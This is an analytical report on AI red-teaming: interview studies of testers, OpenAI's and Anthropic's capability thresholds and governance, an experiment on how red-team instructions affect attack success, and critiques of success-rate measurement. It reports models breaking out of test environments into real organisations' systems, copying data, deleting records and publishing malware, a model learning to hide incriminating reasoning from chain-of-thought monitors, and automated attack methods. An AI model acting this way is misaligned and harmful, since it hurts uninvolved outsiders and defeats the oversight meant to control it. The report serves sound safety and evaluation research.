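The study's second finding is that testing can narrow to what the regulator demands. The comment bot's keyword list is one example. The tester at the shopping platform said that breaches were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it put shareholders first. She said it would not be the least compliant company on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

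Staying just ahead of the worst offender is a rational way to avoid punishment if regulators pursue only that offender. But if every company does this, they can all get worse together without any standing out. A fixed pass mark, such as the standard's 90 per cent, prevents that, at least in principle, but it gives a company little reason to improve from 90 to 99.

The fines in the newer rules are also small. The largest, for a violation that damages someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), which would hardly affect a large company. Officials can also order a company to stop the service, which would affect it more.

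The therapy team, by contrast, evidently did more than the legal minimum despite commercial pressure. When people helping to test the chatbot showed signs of psychological distress, the team met them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The engineer called this a duty, because these people were helping the company. The difference may be partly because the team worked with counselling institutions and could see the people at risk, whereas the comment bot's testers had only a list of words.

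University researchers told Ren and colleagues that they reported problems directly to regulators, which company testers generally avoided doing. Researchers have no product launch to protect, and they may be able to publish a paper about a fault that would be awkward for a company employee to raise.

### Testers who think like the developers

The third finding concerns testers who know the system too well. One university researcher said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults that training suggests, so they attack where the developers expect and become less creative.

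The risk-management expert had nearly the opposite problem. His manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid published attacks, assuming the engineers had already fixed those. That assumption is dangerous for AI models, because known weaknesses often remain and an attack that failed last month may work again after an upgrade. A team that tries only new ideas could miss the attack that an ordinary criminal would try first.

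Experts can also narrow the search. The therapy team's psychologists understood patients but not how people would respond to an AI that acted like a psychologist, so their advice could not replace watching users. One outside firm recruited unusually aggressive users to work alongside its professional testers. These users may well have found faults that insiders missed, but they could tell the firm little about a pupil or an anxious patient.

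In several organisations the same people attacked the system and suggested repairs. One tester's ordinary day included researching threats, running attacks, writing a report and proposing improvements to other departments. Microsoft's central red team, by contrast, only identifies risks. Combining the jobs probably gets simple faults fixed faster, because whoever found a fault can explain it, but it gives testers more reason to look for problems they know how to solve.

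The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the other two. Ren and colleagues did not compare what insiders and outsiders found in the same product, and knowing how a system works can also help a tester find its faults. The tester who got into the weather system presumably needed to understand it.

### Six junior testers against seventeen engineers

On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. On another project, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

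A larger blue team can be reasonable, because one person can find a fault that takes ten people to fix. The difference in seniority seems more serious, because an intern who thinks the design is unsafe has to convince the engineers who built it, and their opinion may affect whether the intern gets a job. The red teams in the study ranged from four to about 50 people. The paper gives the size of the opposing team in only one case, so its claim that defenders usually outnumber testers is based mainly on what participants said.

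Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who worked every day with violent or pornographic material. One tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. Another compared labelling such content to taking part in a psychological experiment for an hour or two. The labels were meant to train automated tools that would eventually spare people this work.

At the shopping platform, testing for pornography gradually became women's work. The tester there said most of the team were men when she joined. Managers worried about the effect on the men's health, so they evidently knew the work was harmful, but they responded by replacing the men with women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

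Of the 15 people in the main interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. This finding is probably out of date, at least for generating attacks, because OpenAI's automated attacker has far outperformed human testers in its trials. One participant was already using ChatGPT to turn a single piece of false news into many convincing versions. The testers' doubts may still be justified when the task is judging whether an answer would hurt a particular reader.

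### What is likely to hold elsewhere

All this evidence comes from 15 participants with an average age of 26. Only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Recruiting through participants' contacts may have brought in people with similar experiences, and those with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. Five were university researchers, who could say less about launch pressure inside a company. Ren and colleagues do not report interviewing the managers whom participants described or checking the accounts against test records, and the paper has no limitations section.

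The most dramatic evidence of managers interfering comes from three people, two of whom worked for outside firms. These firms depend on clients for their next contract, so their testers may face more pressure than a company's own. A junior tester can also mistake a reasonable order for a cover-up. The accounts may still be accurate, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how many Chinese companies suppress their red teams' findings.

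The findings on late testing and pressure to launch are the most likely to apply in other countries. Most products in Singapore's pilot were already in use, and OpenAI launched its sycophantic update despite its expert testers' doubts. Ren and colleagues also summarise research by Ali and colleagues on responsible-AI staff, who try to make AI systems fair and safe. It found that these employees struggled to prioritise ethics when a launch was approaching, and that reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern could put them at personal risk, much as it did for the testers in China who annoyed their bosses.

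The staffing finding also has some support. Widder and colleagues found that companies treated AI ethics work as a low-status chore that often fell to women or other under-represented employees, and Deng and colleagues described fairness work that managers did not recognise and that left people exhausted. These studies concern ethics and fairness reviews more than red-teaming, so they support the general pattern but not the claim that interns commonly test important systems. Microsoft's central red team and the doctors who advise OpenAI are clearly exceptions to that pattern.

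Such official keyword lists are much less likely in countries where the state controls political speech less closely. But a company can reduce testing to a checklist without government help. Ali and colleagues found that responsible-AI staff at metrics-driven companies had trouble expressing ethical concerns as numbers, and Meta's former director of responsible innovation complained of self-assessments that had become box-checking exercises. A tester can easily report a count of banned words to management, but has no such number to support a concern that the bot is being cruel to a grieving user.

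## Catastrophic misuse at OpenAI and Anthropic: harm defined by what a model can do

The school assistant and the shopping chatbot that Ren and colleagues heard about needed very different tests. But if both ran on a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, both would be dangerous, and a terrorist would use whichever was easier to trick. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore test their most capable models for a few dangerous abilities, whatever products the models will go into. They check whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, attack well-defended computer systems, or take over the work of AI researchers.

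Under the EU AI Act, whether a product is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. That purpose is little help in testing for catastrophic misuse, because developers do not intend their chatbots to be used to make nerve gas.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has decided in advance that a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible route from it to such harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

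These criteria exclude most of the harms in the earlier cases. If a chatbot slowly made millions of people lonelier, the total harm might be enormous, but it would not be immediate and people could still remedy it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, and said it would handle persuasion through other rules.

Anthropic's thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company last revised in July.

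| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a person with basic training make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make one without human help | Significantly helps a person with basic training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers a model that can replace the rare specialists needed for a new weapon |
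| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws. Critical: does this against many of the best-defended systems without human help | No threshold |
| AI research | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates the research | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation |

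OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds for AI research at different speeds of progress. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical capability is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI tripled the pace, Anthropic might declare its threshold crossed while OpenAI did not. The comparison is inexact because the companies measure from different baselines, and each also considers whether AI can do the researchers' jobs.

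Anthropic tests its models for skill at cyberattack before release and adds cyber safeguards to the public versions. But its policy sets no threshold for how much skill is too much, so outsiders have less basis for holding the company accountable.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

At OpenAI, a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, along with security against theft of the model. A model that reaches High in AI research needs only the security against theft. A model that reaches Critical in any category needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

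Anthropic once had a similar rule. The first version of its policy, from 2023, paired each level of capability with a fixed set of protections, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists for each threshold, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what it thinks every leading developer should do. It does not promise to follow the second list unilaterally.

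For weapons that a novice could make, Anthropic's own plan includes filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, and bug bounties. The industry-wide list sets a standard based on results, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

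Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The problem is real, but every company in a race can make the same argument, so a threshold that takes rivals into account restrains each of them less. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring its board to approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

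### Testing a model without its safeguards

To find out what a model can do, testers remove most of what a product would add. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, at their most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. Otherwise, a model that refused every question about viruses would score the same as one that couldn't answer them, and a successful jailbreak would show that the score was too low. OpenAI still treats its test results as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

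OpenAI tests the safeguards separately from the model's capabilities. It used to repeat the capability tests on the protected model and look for lower scores, but it now calls this approach flawed. A low score would show only that the safeguards stopped those particular questions, which is weak evidence that they would stop someone who spends a month looking for a way around them. Red-teamers now attack the refusals, filters and monitoring directly.

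OpenAI still had to use judgement when it assessed a model called Astra. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Specialists also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and used them to take control. *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

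### How context returns

The product matters much more once a model has crossed a threshold, because most of the safeguards control who can use the model and for what. An explanation of a browser flaw helps an attacker exploit it as much as it helps an engineer fix it. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users got a more restricted version, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky got one that refused more requests.

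Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, OpenAI also relies on filters and on monitoring that can stop a task.

Some of the monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and they are a less dependable backup with Astra than they were with Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, so the monitors should have less to catch.

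Context also matters inside the companies, whose staff use new models months before customers do and often with fewer restrictions. Before employees could use Astra, it had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on use as well as ability. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets such as the systems for training later models, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model could therefore cross this threshold without becoming more capable if Anthropic gave it more access.

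Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rules for Critical models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

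None of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led a company to withhold a model. OpenAI's tests did delay one, but only by weeks. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under the stricter controls. So OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required while it had one in development and a reason to want it released. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but the purpose of a threshold is to settle those requirements before a company has a product waiting for release.

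OpenAI has since argued for an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. If companies adopted this rule, testers would have a say long before there is a product.

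### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, gave most of the technical work to the Preparedness team. The team researched the risks, ran the tests, made forecasts and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Nobody disputes that separate senior staff now lead the work on each area of risk. OpenAI says the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

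The argument for a single team is partly about accountability. According to TNW, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to a named team afterwards and ask what it had decided. A central team can also see how risks combine. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at cyberattack and can work for a long time without direction might get past the monitoring that the company uses to control every other risk. A biologist who relies on that monitoring to catch a would-be poisoner needs to know what the cybersecurity specialists have found.

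Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the new arrangement as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Experts who work beside the developers can object to a dangerous design while it is still easy to change, which testers in China often could not do. A central team may also write warnings that nobody working on the model reads. The subjects also have little in common, and someone who can judge a laboratory protocol may know nothing about browsers.

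The main danger of working close to development is that the experts face the same deadlines as everyone else. Reporting to a head of safety should protect them somewhat, and gives one person a view of all three areas. But this depends a good deal on who holds the job and for how long. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, both left in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

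Either way, the experts supply evidence but do not decide on release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting it. The board can reverse a decision. A central team would give the chief executive one clear warning, which might be more embarrassing to overrule, but he could still overrule it.

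### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its link to policy

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what the company's newest models could do in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Most companies put such teams in security or research, but Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic's was in its policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark. In March 2026 the company moved the team into the Anthropic Institute, a new group under Clark that studies how powerful AI will affect society.

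This arrangement makes sense if the purpose of a test is partly to warn governments. A finding that a model can help with a pathogen is useful to engineers who build filters, but it may be just as useful to officials who plan for epidemics. The arrangement also keeps the testers at some distance from product deadlines. However, people who work on policy have positions to defend. Anthropic favours a coordinated slowing of frontier AI, and alarming test results strengthen its case, so other people should be able to check those results.

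The Frontier Red Team does not decide on release either. Under Anthropic's policy, specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months on the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They must report their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

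| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defining harm | The Safety Advisory Group approves threat models and recommends changes to the framework; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy; the board approves them after consulting the trust |
| Running tests | Staff under leaders for each area of risk; outside testers | The Frontier Red Team and other staff; outside testers |
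| Fixing faults | Research, safety and security staff | Staff who train the models and build the safeguards |
| Deciding on release | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing |

The Responsible Scaling Officer helps write the rules, interprets them and applies them, which is a lot of power for one employee. Anthropic limits this power by showing the full Risk Report to at least 200 staff, who can report a breach anonymously. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

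### When a test reaches real companies

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had harmed outsiders. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

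That search had missed some test runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In September Anthropic published an assessment of all four incidents. Each happened during an exercise where the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, copied users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

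A test like this is a deployment. It has a purpose, tools and a network the model can reach, and it can hurt people who never agreed to take part. It can be more dangerous than the product, because testers switch off the product's safeguards when they want to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

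The threat model for these tests evidently did not include harm from the tests themselves. Anthropic wrote the instructions, and an outside firm, Irregular, built the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding, neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic decided to make repairs as if it alone were responsible. This seems right, since only Anthropic could decide to run its model without the usual safeguards. It has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models in this way.

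In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had said they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and admitted relying too much on what the models said about their own beliefs. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

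Researchers got much of the evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original records with some details changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

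An unreleased research model had stopped on its own once it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But the same model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

The diagnosis determines who has to fix the problem. Whoever runs the network can close a connection, but only the people who train a model can make it less reckless. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's later models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Both figures are uncertain because the newer models always said, correctly, that they thought the test was simulated.

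Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Better isolation would not have prevented this, because the access was intentional. Testers who want realistic results have a reason to allow such access, but more capable models pose a greater risk to everyone else online.

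### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

After the incidents, Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had much the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

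OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works on an agreed range of subjects and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The delays could matter more than the redactions, because readers can still learn about a model's dangers from a report with a few redactions, but even a complete report comes too late to affect the decision to release the model if it appears a month afterward. The limits on subjects matter too, because an evaluator allowed to test only cybersecurity will not find a problem with biology. Still, these evaluators do not depend on the company's managers for promotion, and they can tell the public what they found, while most testers in the earlier cases could not.

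Anthropic's policy also provides for a formal outside review of its Risk Reports, but requires one only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. By default, the reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so they mostly comment on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

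The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assign responsibility for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public, at every level of the organisation. Someone must manage each risk, others must support and monitor that work, and the board or a similar body must oversee it. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and authority.

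The code does not require a central team, so either version of OpenAI's Preparedness work could comply as long as it is clear who is responsible for what. But the code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattack and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's framework has had no threshold for persuasion since 2025, so to comply, someone at OpenAI has to manage a risk that the framework leaves out.

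## An experiment on red-team instructions: does defining harm change what is found?

OpenAI's framework and the European code list different harms, but comparing companies cannot show how much such a list affects testing, because the companies also differ in their models, products and staff. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment that kept the model and the attacker the same and changed only the instructions.

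The researchers began with their review of 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions were a single line, while others ran to more than 500 words. Human testers were often told not to do certain things, such as delete data, while AI attackers were commonly told that no legal or ethical limits applied. The researchers found thirteen ways in which exercises differ, and in the experiment they looked mainly at four: how precisely the instructions name the harm, how long they are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm.

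### How the experiment worked

The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. They came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's instructions asked crowdworkers in 2022 to make a chatbot "behave badly". A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, the body and the mind) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets.

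A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read each set and wrote 100 attack prompts. These rarely worked at first, so the attacker improved them with a standard method called PAIR, in which it reads the target's reply and tries again. The targets were three Mistral models, GLM-4.7-Flash itself and the larger GLM-5.2. This produced 22,500 attacks, but the researchers could analyse only 20,812 because some of the models' responses failed.

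Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on whether it broke "ethical, legal, or safety guidelines" and did what the attacker had asked. A score of 6 or more counted as a success. The scoring instructions were the same for all 45 sets, so the definition of harm varied for the attacker but not for the judge.

In a real exercise, the definition of harm usually affects both the search and the marking, as it did at Meta. The experiment can show something only about the effect on the search.

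### More detail did not reliably find more harm

The table gives the attack success rate at each level of detail.

| Kind of harm | Broad term only | Narrower category | Narrower category and one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% (losing control of one's decisions or work) | 18.9% (misuse of intellectual property) | 15.3% (copying a long passage from a novel) |
| Physical | 14.6% (injury or damage to property) | 13.1% (loss of life) | 12.5% (making the poison ricin) |
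| Psychological | 20.7% (damage to mental health) | 16.0% (self-harm) | 22.7% (a method of self-injury) |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

In 1,000 attacks, the broadest instructions would produce about 183 successes, the middle level 161 and the most specific 173. The increase from the middle level to the most specific comes entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the attacker succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific.

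Feffer and colleagues suggest that specific instructions can lead attackers to the requests that developers guard against most heavily. On GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, but those aimed at ricin only 5.3 per cent. A company that tested only for well-known poisons might therefore overestimate how well its model is protected against physical harm.

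The researchers chose the level of detail themselves and applied every level to every template, so the results are experimental evidence that the wording mattered. They are weaker evidence that detail itself mattered, because each step also changed the subject. Autonomy harm is a loss of control over one's own decisions at the least detailed level and copying a science-fiction novel at the most detailed. The attacker may have done worse there because models resist copying novels better than they resist undermining a user's independence. A cleaner test would have kept copyright as the subject at all three levels and varied only the detail.

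The researchers also used odds ratios to compare the effects of the kind of harm and the model under test. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, so a success rate of 17 per cent means odds of about one to five. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. Starting from 17 per cent, the first change would raise the success rate to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent.

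Feffer and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. That is true of these five models, but they were all fairly easy to attack. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model with much stronger defences, changing the model typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 5.7, up from 1.31. Dividing the odds by 5.7 would cut a 17 per cent success rate to about 3.5 per cent. A company choosing between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one should therefore expect the model to matter far more than the instructions.

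### Definitions went with fewer successes

Attacks succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time when the instructions came from a template with explicit harm definitions, and 18.7 per cent of the time when they did not. Most of the gap was in psychological harm, where the rates were 15.5 and 22.6 per cent. For physical harm, attacks succeeded very slightly more often with definitions.

The experiment does not show that defining harm makes testers less effective. The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but whether harm was defined depended on the template. Only the templates from Meta and the AI Security Institute defined harm, so the comparison is between those two and the other three, which differ in many other ways. Under Meta's original instructions, testers also had to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages under about 30 words. If either rule remained after the rewriting,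 it could have weakened the attacks.

The large number of attacks does not solve this problem, because another 20,000 would measure the five templates more precisely without showing which of their features made the difference. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and their checks illustrate it. In the main analysis, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time if definitions had no effect. When a stronger model wrote the instructions and attacks, the figure was about 18 per cent. It became tiny only when the researchers stopped allowing for other differences between the templates, even though those differences might explain the gap.

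The label "no definition" is also doubtful. To produce the 45 sets, the researchers gave the rewriting model a definition of each harm, and some of these definitions reached the attacker. One rewritten version of Anthropic's instructions, which counts as having no definition, defines copyright harm as the misuse or abuse of someone's intellectual property. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing a formal list of categories with a definition mentioned in passing.

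Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time with worked examples and 14.4 per cent without, a larger difference than for definitions and in the opposite direction. The examples also came with the templates, so the same caution applies. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

That explanation is plausible for a language model, since GLM-4.7-Flash refused to write attacks until the researchers switched off its reasoning mode. But a nurse who reads a definition of a dosing error will not refuse to look for one. All five templates were written for people, but no people took part as testers, so nobody knows whether the result holds for them.

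Definitions might improve the test even if they did lower the success rate. Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts on the tool that summarises patient records. One team has no definition and gets 19 successes, of which 15 are rude remarks and four are errors about medicines. The other is instructed to look for missing allergies, wrong doses and invented diagnoses, and gets 15 successes, all of these kinds. The second team has the lower rate, but the hospital learns much more from it. A definition can also narrow a search too far, as the keyword list did for the Chinese comment bot, and the success rate alone does not show whether a definition has helped or harmed the test.

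Instructions can also specify who the tester is supposed to be. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker characters to imitate, including a political strategist and a yoga instructor. The attacker then succeeded more often than an existing method, but the size of the gain depended on the character. When 11 industry practitioners wrote their own characters, they were more reluctant to escalate harmful content in the first person. Asking staff to write as themselves may therefore produce milder tests than asking them to invent a character.

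### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why such rates are hard to compare. They say people who test AI models often make a mistake that would be obvious in a medical trial, similar to comparing the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on an old one.

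In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. But the new method got 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if any of them worked, whereas the older method was judged on a single final reply. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of working, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once about 98 per cent of the time. The higher score might therefore come from the number of tries, and so might GPT-Red's lead over human testers.

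Chouldechova and colleagues also asked an old Llama model the same harmful questions 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary widely. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on that model. The comparison is rough because different judges marked the two tests, but the best jailbreak appears to have done little better than repeated asking.

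Another problem is that some requests labeled harmful are harmless. One dataset of 160 prompts, each supposed to break an AI company's rules, includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten prompts on political activity. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous on this test, though it might have done little wrong.

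Judges make mistakes too, and may make more on some kinds of reply than on others. Suppose two sets of instructions both have a true success rate of 13 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of real successes. If it wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless replies to one set and 7 per cent of those to the other, the measured rates will be about 14 and 18 per cent. Feffer and colleagues found roughly the same gap between templates with and without definitions.

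The experiment kept effort equal by producing the same number of prompts from each set of instructions and improving them in the same way, but the targets still differed. Asking a chatbot to take over somebody's decisions is a different task from asking it for a chapter of a novel, and success at one is not equivalent to success at the other. The researchers accept this and treat the success rate as a rough sign of where instructions made a difference.

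They also argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without seeing the instructions behind it, and that companies should at least describe the instructions if publishing them would be risky. This is good advice for success rates, but it matters less for a single serious finding. Microsoft, for example, did not need to know how often other attacks had failed before it fixed EchoLeak.

### Old definitions in new tests

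Many testers do not write their own definition of harm because they start from a dataset that already contains one. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use datasets of red-teaming prompts. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones.

The people who reused datasets usually adopted their categories of harm too. Two took harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection from 2023, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 kinds of harm. Reusing datasets was sensible because little else was available when some of them began, and using the same prompts as earlier researchers made results comparable. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely questioned a definition once it was built into a dataset.

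One researcher had judged chatbots' replies with a classifier from Meta's 2021 Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project, and said he had used the project's definition of toxicity. The project's instructions are public because Feffer and colleagues used them as one of their five templates. Under them, testers had to mark whether each reply would be acceptable in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".

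That standard was reasonable for a chatbot that made small talk in 2021, but it suits other products badly. A villain's threats would fail it even if a novelist had asked for them, while a polite summary that left out a patient's penicillin allergy would pass. A developer who reuses the classifier for a hospital tool also adopts its standard for how strangers should talk to each other.

The software used to filter a dataset can also determine what counts as harm. Another researcher used OpenAI's moderation tool to find suspicious prompts in real conversations, then kept those whose replies Meta's Llama Guard flagged as harmful, so the collection contains only problems that both tools detected. Gehrmann and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed most of the violations that worried financial firms. A bank that tested its chatbot with a collection like this would probably miss them too.

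The framing experiment's judge used scoring instructions from the earlier work on PAIR, which refer in general terms to ethical, legal and safety guidelines. This made the 45 sets easier to compare, but it also meant that a study of harm definitions relied on a very vague definition.

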